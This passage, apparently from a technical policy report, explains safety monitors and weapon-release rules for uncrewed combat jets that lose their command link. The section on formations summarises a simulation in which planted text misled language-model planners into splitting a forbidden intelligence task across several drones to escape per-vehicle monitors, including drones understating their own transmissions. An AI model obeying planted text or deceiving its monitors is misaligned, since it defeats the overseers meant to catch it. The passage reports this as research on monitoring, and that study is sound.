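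A jet flying straight at the border moves forward one turn radius before it is parallel to the border. If half a second passes between the measurement and the start of the turn, the jet covers another 125 meters. The monitor must therefore act about 2.4 kilometers from the border. The table shows how that distance varies with the circumstances, assuming the same half-second delay.

| Situation at 250 m/s | Distance at which the monitor must act |
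|---|---|
| Straight at the border, 3 g turn | 2.4 km |
| At 30 degrees to the border, 3 g turn | 0.4 km |
| Straight at the border, 3 g turn, 50 m/s tailwind | 3.2 km |
| Straight at the border, but able to turn at only 2 g | 3.8 km |

A real monitor needs more room than this because the jet hardly turns while rolling into the bank, and its estimated position may be wrong. In the earlier example, a jet that had flown for 40 minutes without satellite navigation had a 95 percent position error of 2.6 kilometers, more than the turn itself requires. With that error, the monitor would have to act about 5 kilometers out.

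The prediction also depends on the jet's weight. If the jet is 10 percent heavier than the weight used by the monitor, the same lift turns it at only about 2.7 g, and it overshoots by about 260 meters. A monitor that took its weight figure from a faulty autopilot, like the one on the YFQ-42A that crashed, would have the same error.

### Switching to a backup

The simplest design, known as Simplex, lets the mission software fly the jet until the last safe moment, then switches full control to the backup. In the border example, the backup takes over when the jet is 2.4 kilometers from the line, then rolls it and turns at 3 g. A single fixed maneuver like this is relatively easy to verify and easy to understand.

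The designers must also decide when the monitor should give control back to the mission software. If it does so as soon as the jet is safe, the software may turn the jet back toward its target, and the jet will repeatedly turn toward the border and away again. Repeated switching can also wear out the equipment that moves the control surfaces. A latched design keeps the backup in control until the jet meets a separate condition, such as being several kilometers from the border and flying away from it. On a CCA, the monitor could also count these interventions and start the return home after the third, since mission software that keeps heading for a border probably has a fault.

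### Adjusting each command

The other main design changes a command only as much as safety requires. It uses a safety margin, h, that must never fall below zero. For the border, a suitable margin is

h = distance to the border − distance the jet needs to turn away

When the jet flies straight at the border without turning, h shrinks by 250 meters every second. When it turns as hard as it can, h stays constant, because the room it needs falls as fast as the border approaches. The barrier condition limits how quickly h may shrink:

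dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a constant the engineers choose. The maximum rate at which h may fall shrinks as h does, and reaches zero when h is zero. In the table, γ is 0.1 per second and the jet is pointing straight at the border.

| Margin h | Distance to the border | Fastest permitted loss of margin | What the jet must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 5.4 km | 300 m/s | Anything it likes, since it can lose only 250 m/s |
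| 2,500 m | 4.9 km | 250 m/s | Start turning if it gets any closer |
| 1,250 m | 3.6 km | 125 m/s | Turn at half its maximum rate, or about 1.7 g |
| 0 | 2.4 km | 0 | Turn at the full 3 g |

In each cycle, the filter searches for the permitted command closest to the one the mission software requested:

minimize |command − requested command|², subject to the barrier condition

If the request already satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it. If the mission software's request is to fly straight ahead at 3.6 kilometers, the filter changes it to a turn of about 1.7 g, the gentlest turn allowed.

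A larger γ makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With a γ of 0.5 per second, it doesn't intervene until the jet is 2.9 kilometers from the border, and must then tighten the turn much more quickly. A smaller γ gives a smoother flight but leaves the mission software less usable airspace near the border.

Hobbs and colleagues compared both designs in a simulation in which the main controller kept accelerating a vehicle toward an obstacle. The two designs allowed a similar range of positions and speeds, though the barrier filter was slightly more cautious. The filter also acted more gradually, but it needs more computing power and must solve an optimization problem in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution. A CCA could therefore use a barrier filter for routine corrections and a switch as the last resort, though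 engineers would then have to verify both.

### The record on crewed fighters

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from crewed fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a switching monitor that treats the pilot as the unverified controller. It continuously predicts the path of a recovery maneuver and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

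In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. Three quarters of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of those crashes. The 98 percent is a claim about capability rather than a measured reduction in deaths,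 and both organizations helped develop the system. But the rescued pilots are good evidence that a simple monitor with one simple maneuver works on a fighter in ordinary service.

The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or when equipment it depends on has failed. The order reflects how pilots would react. One told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

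In 1995, the researchers had pilots fly toward the ground at different speeds and angles and recover when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time there was less than that to spare. A jet flying at 250 meters per second covers 375 meters in that time. A CCA has no pilot aboard to disturb, so its monitor could act earlier, but a wider margin would close off some low routes through mountains that the jet might need to avoid radar.

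Under the rule about failed equipment, the protection can disappear just when the aircraft needs it. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea suffered a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after takeoff. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that essential systems, including the inertial navigation system and Auto GCAS, began to fail in less than 30 seconds. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, mismatched instruments disoriented the pilot, who descended too low to recover and ejected at 710 feet. A CCA's monitor should therefore have its own power supply and, as far as possible, its own sensors.

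Auto GCAS also relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If a CCA's monitor did the same, a false GPS position would make it check the jet's path against the wrong terrain.

The ground is an unusually easy hazard to monitor, because it doesn't move, maps show where it is, and climbing nearly always avoids it. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* describes a project called Have Remy, which aims to use AI to help fighters avoid surface-to-air missiles, much as Auto GCAS helps them avoid the ground. Avoiding missiles is much harder, because the jet may not detect a missile in time, and the missile changes course when the jet does. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could protect a CCA from enemy fire.

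### The ASTM standard

The standards organization ASTM publishes F3269, a civil standard for runtime assurance written with uncrewed aircraft in mind. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active. It replaced a 2017 edition. It is not public whether the certification basis for the American CCAs cites the standard.

The standard divides a runtime assurance system into four verified parts. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's behavior with its limits, a recovery function provides the backup, and a switch connects either the backup or the unverified software to the aircraft. Because the switch accepts only one source at a time, this structure fits Simplex better than a barrier filter, but Hobbs and colleagues say the second edition makes designs that filter commands possible.

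ASTM distinguishes between an inner threshold, which triggers the backup, and an outer limit, which the aircraft must never cross. In the border example, the threshold is the line 2.4 kilometers out and the limit is the border. Designers must account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If the backup can't keep the aircraft inside the outer limit, the system has failed, and the standard provides no further protection.

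Designers must also work out the system's coverage:

coverage = conditions in which a monitor works ∩ conditions in which a backup works

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two. Suppose a jet has a terrain map for the whole region, but its backup turn works only above 150 meters per second. Below that speed, the monitor can predict a crash that the jet can't prevent. ASTM requires designers to ensure that the aircraft uses the system only within its coverage. In combat, a CCA might have to leave that coverage, perhaps by flying off the edge of its map to escape a missile.

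The standard also allows a person to act as the backup. That makes sense for a drone with a reliable link, but a CCA that has lost its link needs a backup on board.

ASTM says runtime assurance lets companies upgrade the unverified software after certification with fewer changes to the approval, but it also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for poor software. The calculation is the same as for link losses in the earlier risk budget. If an update triggers the backup 100 times as often, the jet breaks limits 100 times as often, even with the same monitor and backup. An authority that wants to approve updates quickly should therefore set a maximum rate at which each new version may trigger the monitor, and the program should measure that rate before using the new version in combat.

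### Checking the data as it arrives

The input manager matters because a monitor with bad data can steer a healthy jet into a mountain. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center and Saarland University spent about a year adding such checks to a family of research drones. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) describes how they used Lola, a language that turns streams of sensor readings into new streams. For example, one rule tracks the greatest height so far by comparing each new valid reading with the previous maximum.

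Rules written in Lola can run in a fixed amount of memory as long as they don't need to wait indefinitely for future readings. This mattered because the monitor shared a computer with the flight controls and could have caused a crash by using up the memory. The engineers had to add trigonometry and decimal arithmetic to the language before it could handle aircraft data.

Adolf and colleagues ran the checks on recorded flight logs and on a flight computer on a test rig. They found the checks very useful for debugging, but the work doesn't show how well the monitors would perform in the air. Most of the rules, like the NASA monitors described earlier, report a problem without correcting it. Adolf and colleagues suggest that a monitor could also start contingency procedures, which is what a CCA without a link would need.

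### When two limits conflict

Turning away from a border can send a jet into a mountain or another aircraft. Designers can give each hazard its own monitor and have a separate program respond to the most urgent hazard first, as a pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues note that this makes each monitor easier to verify, but that the jet may cross a boundary to avoid the ground. A combined system instead looks for one maneuver that satisfies every limit, but it takes longer to develop and costs more. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system for fighters that is designed to avoid collisions with both the ground and other aircraft.

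Separate monitors can also let a jet enter a space where it can't turn around. Suppose a CCA flies at 250 meters per second down the middle of a dead-end corridor 4 kilometers wide. The monitor for the far end doesn't act until the jet is 2.4 kilometers from that end. The jet then needs 2.25 kilometers to one side to make its turn, but the side of the corridor is only 2 kilometers away. A combined check would have kept the jet out, because the jet needs a width of 4.5 kilometers to turn around at that speed. The check could also have slowed the jet to 200 meters per second, at which it needs only about 2.9 kilometers.

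Sometimes no maneuver will satisfy every limit. ASTM requires a rule for choosing between monitors that disagree, and suggests selecting the backup with the lowest risk. For a CCA, people have to rank the risks before the flight. Most people would probably accept a brief border crossing to avoid hitting a crewed fighter. It is harder to say whether the jet should cross a border to save itself, and the answer depends on whose border it is.

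### Somewhere safe to go

Unlike a car, a jet can't stop in flight, so its backup usually ends in a holding circle, which may not fit in the available space. At 250 meters per second in a 30-degree bank, the circle is about 22 kilometers across, more than twice the width of the 10-kilometer return corridor in the earlier example. Slowing to 150 meters per second shrinks it to about 8 kilometers, which fits.

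A mathematical proof that the jet stays safe while circling holds only until the fuel runs low, so the monitor should also confirm that the jet can still reach a runway from the circle. That check requires much of the same information as the contingency logic. The sensible backup is also often the route home in the lost-link profile, so any error in that profile becomes an error in the backup.

Over enemy territory, there may be no safe place. A planner can keep the circle away from known missile batteries, but a battery that hasn't switched on its radar won't appear on the map. A monitor can at best send the jet to the place that seemed safest in its latest data.

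### Monitoring a whole formation

A group of drones can break a rule even if no single drone does. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulation of three drones and a ground vehicle, each with a language model as its planner. The mission's rules barred the group from assembling a complete intelligence profile of a certain site without approval. Misleading text planted in the mission data led the planners to divide that job among the four vehicles, each of which stayed within its own limits.

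The group broke three rules: it gathered the prohibited profile, it exceeded its shared limit on radio transmissions, and one drone entered a sensitive zone without authorization. Kekatos's team compared three kinds of monitor, first with no faults, then with one report missing, and finally with one vehicle unable to transmit because of jamming.

| Monitor | No faults | One report missing | One vehicle jammed | False all-clears in total |
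|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor on each vehicle | Found 0 of 3 | Found 0 of 3 | Found 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Central monitor that ignores missing reports | Found 3 | Found 2 | Found 1 | 3 |
| Central monitor that tracks missing reports | Found 3 | Found 2, with 1 unknown | Found 1, with 2 unknown | 0 |

Tracking missing reports let the monitor report "unknown" when it lacked evidence, instead of reporting that all was well, but it didn't find any more violations. The monitor detected missing reports by numbering every report, and it used a separate clock to detect when a vehicle had stopped sending reports.

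As with a lost-link timer, a longer limit on that clock causes fewer false alarms but slower detection. A two-second limit on silence produced about 2.9 false alarms per mission. A five-second limit reduced that to about 0.5, and a ten-second limit eliminated false alarms, but the monitor then took about nine seconds to detect jamming.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the logic in simulation, and they say the results don't measure how accurately it would detect violations in real operations. They assumed that a misled planner couldn't falsify its vehicle's reports, except in one exploratory test, where vehicles understated their transmissions and an independent radio sensor detected it. An adversary who spread the task over several missions would escape detection. Most importantly for a CCA, the monitor reports violations to people but never takes control of a vehicle.

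A jet that has lost its link can't receive the central monitor's warning, so it needs a stricter rule. In one of the simulated missions, the group was allowed to transmit 900 bytes in total and each vehicle up to 500. Four vehicles sent 300 each, which kept them within their individual limits but brought the total to 1,200. If each vehicle had to keep to 225 bytes whenever it lost contact, four of them could never exceed 900. Fixed shares like this work for totals such as transmissions or missiles fired, but not for a rule that depends on what the other jets have seen or on whether somebody has since given permission.

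### What the monitor can't measure

Every monitor depends on quantities that the aircraft can measure and predict on board, so a false position undermines the monitor as well as the jet's checks on its orders. A monitor can't enforce a limit that depends on something no sensor detects, such as whether the people in a village expect an attack.

The need for measurable quantities matters most for weapons. A monitor could check that an authenticated order covers a target, that the order hasn't expired, and that the target's estimated position is outside a prohibited area. But a barrier condition requires a numerical value for h, and no instrument measures whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees, whether its occupants are trying to surrender, or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. Engineers could train a neural network to estimate some of these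 things from camera images, but the monitor would then contain a component as difficult to verify as the mission software it is supposed to limit. An attack that passes a simple monitor's checks may therefore still be unlawful.

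## Weapon release after communications are lost

American policy depends mainly on who selected the target, and doesn't rely on software to judge whether an attack is lawful. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023, governs these weapons. In both editions, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A CCA could be either, depending on what its software is allowed to do with its missiles after communications are lost.

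### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected.

The sentence appeared in a paragraph on weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process. Other weapons could still go ahead if three senior officials approved them before formal development and again before fielding. The policy therefore allowed a jet designed to choose new targets after losing its link, but only with those officials' approval at both stages.

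A stored copy from a Pentagon web address still has the 2012 text, with administrative changes from 2017. Readers of that copy could easily mistake the sentence for current policy.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) canceled the older edition. The table compares the clauses most relevant to a jet that has lost its command link.

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
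|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and engage new targets | No such sentence |
| An engagement that can't stay within its limits | Limit on time only. The weapon stops or seeks operator input | Limits on time, area and other conditions. The weapon stops or obtains operator input |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular group, not a class or type |
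| Supervised defense without senior review | Crewed platforms and installations | Also deployed uncrewed vehicles, against materiel targets |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Can't remove the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

The 2023 edition drops the sentence on lost communications but keeps part of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. If a CCA attacks only the pilot's chosen targets while the link works but starts choosing its own when the link fails, it has such a mode and needs the senior review, just as it did under the old edition.

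The 2023 directive no longer includes an explicit duty to design for the failure. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do, so a jet that attacks a new target because of a software error still fits the definition. The directive's general requirement to minimize failures covers the error, and its list of causes includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. But under a sentence added in 2023, minimizing failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Testers now have to judge how much risk is acceptable instead of checking a design against a plain prohibition.

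The rule for ending an engagement became stricter when its wording changed from "seek" input to "obtain" input. A jet without a link can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but it can't obtain an answer, so it has to stop if it can't finish the attack within its set time and area. If the jet is still within those limits, the clause doesn't require it to stop merely because the link has failed.

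The 2023 edition may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 edition is the latest public text.

### A target chosen before the link failed

Suppose a pilot selects an enemy fighter, orders a CCA to attack it, and loses the link 20 seconds later. Both editions allow the jet to finish the attack as a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition of such a weapon allows software to track the target, decide when to fire and guide the missile, as long as an operator controls the choice of target.

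Confirming that a target is still the authorized one is difficult. If the jet loses track of a fighter flying at 250 meters per second, after a minute the fighter could be anywhere within 15 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 700 square kilometers. If the jet then detects two aircraft in that area, it has to choose between them, which is target selection. A careful design would end the authorization when the track breaks, unless the jet's sensors can identify the original aircraft again.

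An AIM-120 can also home in on the wrong aircraft, because it finishes its flight using its own radar, which switches on as it nears the target. The directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the radar will find only selected targets. In a crewed fighter, the pilot applies those tactics, for example by checking that no friendly aircraft is close to the target. On a CCA without a link, software would have to apply them using increasingly outdated position reports from friendly aircraft.

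A bridge that was empty when the pilot selected it may also have a bus on it ten minutes later. A supervisor could call off the attack if the link still worked, but once it is lost, the main safeguard is an expiry time on the order. The directive sets no maximum, so commanders have to decide how long an unsupervised attack order should stay valid.

### A new aircraft that fits an approved group

Suppose the pilot has approved an attack on four enemy fighters, and the jet detects another after the link fails. The 2023 edition defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft". A model of aircraft doesn't count. If the pilot had instead ordered an attack on any fighter of a certain model inside a certain area before 14:30, the jet would be selecting each target itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon system. The limits on area and time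 make the order safer but don't change the jet's classification.

A fifth fighter that flies in formation with the four is harder to classify. If it was hidden behind one of the others on radar when the pilot approved the attack, it was arguably already part of the group. If it took off later, the pilot never selected it. The uncrewed jet's sensor data may look the same in both cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* questions whether the definitions have enough nuance for different kinds of target groups.

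Designers can avoid the problem by storing the four individual tracks in the order and treating any other aircraft as unapproved. The jet may then have to let a dangerous enemy go. If two enemy groups merge and the jet can no longer identify the four aircraft the pilot selected, it should hold fire on all of them.

### A missile fired at the jet

A jet that detects an incoming missile 25 kilometers away, closing at 1,250 meters per second, has 20 seconds before impact. If its lost-link threshold is 30 seconds, the jet could be hit before it declares its link lost.

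A jet that shoots down a missile by itself is acting as an autonomous weapon system, because no person selected the missile as a target. The 2023 edition exempts such a system from the senior review if it is "operator-supervised" and defends deployed uncrewed vehicles only against materiel targets, meaning equipment. The older exemption covered only the defense of crewed platforms and installations.

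A missile clearly counts as materiel, but a jet without a link may not count as operator-supervised. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a jet cut off by jamming doesn't qualify, so the exemption is unavailable when it is most likely to be needed. On a looser reading, a jet designed for supervision still qualifies while its link is down. The strict reading fits the wording better, because the design has to allow for failures. The Pentagon has not made public how it applies the clause to CCAs.

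The looser reading could also allow more than shooting down missiles. The exemption for crewed platforms covers only local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. The Pentagon's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel, so someone could argue that a jet defending itself may also attack the crewed fighter that launched the missile. Designers shouldn't assume that the exemption goes that far.

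A CCA can also protect itself by turning away and releasing decoys, neither of which attacks anything. A separate exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and the 2012 edition gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. The jet could therefore jam the missile's radar without an operator or a senior review. These defenses are probably more practical, because hitting a small, fast missile with another missile is difficult.

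### The senior review

A CCA meant to choose its own targets after losing its link needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it for fielding. The officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within set limits, accounts for risks to non-targets and has had a legal review. Before fielding, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

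The review could slow the Air Force's plan to keep replacing the mission software. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. An update that gives a semi-autonomous jet an autonomous mode also requires a review, but one that only improves formation flying probably doesn't.

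Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or any that did had received a waiver, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for urgent military need.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, with an unclassified explanation, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. They recommend also requiring a notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected. Whether the FQ-42 or FQ-44 has undergone the review is not public.

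### Is the policy too permissive?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the policy's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, stresses that it has no human-in-the-loop rule, which would require a person to approve each attack. The text instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this means broader human involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person could assess the surroundings and then send out a weapon that operates by itself.

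Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons. It notes that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy.

Horowitz is right about what the policy requires, but lost links strengthen the objection to the policy. A commander's judgment before takeoff becomes less reliable as the flight goes on, and nobody can correct it while the jet is out of contact. Relying on that judgment is easier to defend for a five-minute attack over open sea than for a two-hour patrol near a city. The removal of the lost-communications sentence also supports the view that the policy is too permissive, although the tighter rules on target groups and engagement limits count against that view.

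### The Senate's 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them,
- include a way to intervene or end the use of force,
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control,
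- give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The committee drew mostly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and partly on one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The two bills would affect a jet without a link differently. The Coons–Reed bill, in the U.S. Senate (2026) draft, calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight", which no one can provide for a jet that is out of contact.

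Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require a fail-safe for manual control when an autonomous system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed". But its requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision and intervention only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that intervention isn't practicable for a jet designed to fly beyond radio range. The final law's effect on CCAs may depend on whether it keeps those qualifications.

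Other proposals would draw the line in different places. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026) covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention by, or communication with, an operator. Because of the word "or", a CCA that finished an attack on a target the pilot had already chosen would count as autonomous. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use but exempt missile defense systems.

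None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its own version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Basumallik and colleagues describe a milder provision in the House committee's draft that would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

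A Senate vote to move the bill forward failed on 14 July, with 50 in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes to pass (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats were objecting to the handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026), so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the weapons rules have. By mid-November, Republicans had only weeks left to pass their priorities before losing their majority (Brest, *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, lawmakers will have to start again.

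### Intervening without a link

A duty to enable manual control makes sense when an enemy has falsified the jet's navigation but the command link still works. A supervisor can then take over the decisions by giving the jet more detailed orders. If jamming blocks every link, no mechanism on the jet can restore manual control. Engineers can then provide only a safe default, such as blocking the weapons and flying home.

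They can also make intervention possible under heavier jamming. A "stop" order contains very little data compared with what a normal link carries, so a transmitter can send it slowly and put much more energy into each bit. If the normal link carries 100,000 bits a second and a backup channel carries only 10, each bit on the backup has 10,000 times the energy at the same transmitter power. A jammer that can block the normal link from at most 25 kilometers away would have to come within about 250 meters to block the backup, or use 10,000 times the power.

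The backup is slow, though. A stop order with a 64-bit authentication code and a counter might be 100 bits long and take ten seconds to send. That is fast enough to cancel an attack several minutes away, but it may be too late if the jet is about to fire. A mountain can also block the backup as completely as the normal link.

Another approach is to let the jet fire only while it keeps receiving permission, so a supervisor can end an attack by not renewing permission. This arguably meets a duty to let people stop the use of force, even when the link fails. But it also lets an enemy keep the jet from firing by jamming the link.

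### A lockout in the contingency logic

A weapons lockout prevents the jet from releasing a weapon unless certain conditions hold. In the strictest version, the rule might be

release allowed = target selected ∧ track unbroken ∧ order still valid ∧ target inside area ∧ position trusted ∧ link working

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one false condition blocks the weapon. "Position trusted" means that the jet's satellite and inertial positions agree.

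The table shows three possible settings for a jet that has lost its link.

| Setting | Target chosen earlier | New aircraft of an approved type | Incoming missile | Approval under the 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lockout | Hold fire | Hold fire | Evade or jam | No senior review |
| Selected targets only | Fire within the set time and area | Hold fire | Evade or jam | No senior review |
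| Autonomous mode | Fire | Fire | Evade, jam or shoot | Senior review |

"Selected targets only" matches the sentence the Pentagon removed in 2023. The rule keeps the jet useful when an enemy jams the link mid-attack, without letting it choose new targets. To apply it, engineers remove the "link working" condition for orders the supervisor has marked as valid without a link. A supervisor who expects to need a last chance to call off the attack can leave an order unmarked.

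For unmarked orders, the lockout should have its own timer, much shorter than the one for declaring lost link. With a 30-second timer, the jet could fire half a minute after its last contact, when an enemy fighter might have moved 7.5 kilometers. A three-second timer would prevent that, but in the earlier example of 30 dropouts an hour, averaging two seconds each, it would block the weapons about seven times an hour. Each block would last two seconds on average, or about 13 seconds an hour in total. A false lockout does much less harm than a false declaration of lost link, because the jet stays on patrol.

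An enemy could still exploit the short timer with the on-off jamming described earlier. If the link works for one second in every 30, the lockout blocks the weapons for 26 seconds of each cycle and lets the jet fire during the other four. The supervisor may not have time to send a stop order in the one second the link works. The lockout should therefore also block the weapons unless the link has worked for most of the past minute. After a declared lost link, the lockout should stay on until the supervisor confirms the attack again.

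The lockout works best if mission software can't bypass it. American aircraft and weapons share a standard electrical connection, MIL-STD-1760, which includes a separate signal for release consent. If only the lockout could send that signal, a faulty or hacked mission program couldn't release a weapon by itself. If the lockout lost power, the signal would stop and the weapon would stay on the jet.

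The lockout can't recall a missile the jet has already fired. It also shouldn't stop the jet from sending that missile guidance updates, because a missile searching with old information is more likely to find the wrong aircraft.

### Who would verify it

The airworthiness authority would check that the lockout can't endanger the flight, but it may not check whether the lockout blocks the right attacks. NATO's airworthiness code excludes weapon release. Under Directive 3000.09, the military department that owns the weapon is mainly responsible for verifying and testing it. For a CCA, that is the Department of the Air Force. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, and the director of operational test and evaluation assesses the weapons that the director's office oversees. The three senior officials get involved only if the jet has an autonomous mode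 that no exemption covers.

The Senate draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. After that cut, the office would struggle to check every new version of the mission software independently.

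The directive also requires engineers to confirm, after a weapon's first operational tests, that each software change leaves critical safety features intact. If a change alters how the system can move from one state to another, such as by allowing a jet to go from "holding after lost link" to "attacking", the whole system may need new operational tests. If the lockout is separate from the mission software, engineers can show that an update can't add that transition, so they have less to retest.

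The rule has six conditions, so testers can check all 64 combinations and confirm that only one releases a weapon. It is much harder to show that each condition is true when the software reports it as true, especially "track unbroken", which depends on radar and perhaps on learned components. Testers could cut the link, immediately fly a second aircraft across the target's path, and see which aircraft the jet follows. They could also use an inert missile and let the order expire a second before launch. The public accounts of the two American CCA missile launches in 2026 don't describe any test like these.

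## How far certified logic limits an unsupervised jet in combat

A weapons lockout stops a jet from firing without a link, but the jet must still either stay in the fight or leave it. The Air Force could make every CCA withdraw once it declares lost link. It could instead let the jet continue its assigned mission within set limits, or have a commander choose the behavior before takeoff. Which design the FQ-42 and FQ-44 use is not public.

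### Always withdraw

In September 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that a CCA that lost communications would return to base by default. *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control* (Breaking Defense, 2024) reports that he said armed CCAs had to be under "tight control", which for him included line-of-sight communications. "We're not going to have aircraft going out and doing engagements uncontrolled," he said.

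A jet that flies home when its command link fails can't attack the wrong target, and nobody has to rely on an order that a pilot gave 20 minutes earlier. A fixed route home is also easier to certify than a tactical decision, and friendly air defenders can plan for it.

Kendall acknowledged in the same remarks that a return to base "takes them out of the fight". An enemy who learns the rule can remove a CCA from combat without shooting at it. Suppose a jet declares lost link after 30 seconds and turns straight for home, and an enemy jams it for ten minutes. By the time a supervisor can recall it, the jet has flown 142 kilometers toward base and needs another nine and a half minutes to come back. This detour cuts the 25 minutes of patrol fuel in the earlier example to less than six. If the enemy can keep jets away this way on six sorties out of ten, a fleet of 500 does the work of 200.

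A CCA with both radio and satellite links would withdraw less often, because an enemy would have to block both. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an F-35 pilot commanded an MQ-20 by satellite in May 2026, and Defense News (2026) reported in July that a CCA had completed a beyond-line-of-sight strike on a simulated target. Neither test shows whether the Air Force has kept Kendall's default.

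### Continue within set limits

Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the boldest case for letting a jet continue its mission after its link fails. In an opinion piece excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2024), he argues that the war in Ukraine has shown how easily an enemy can cut drones off from their operators, and he calls for more machines that decide for themselves what to destroy and whom to kill. That goes well beyond finishing an assigned mission, and under current American policy a jet that chose its own targets would need the senior review.

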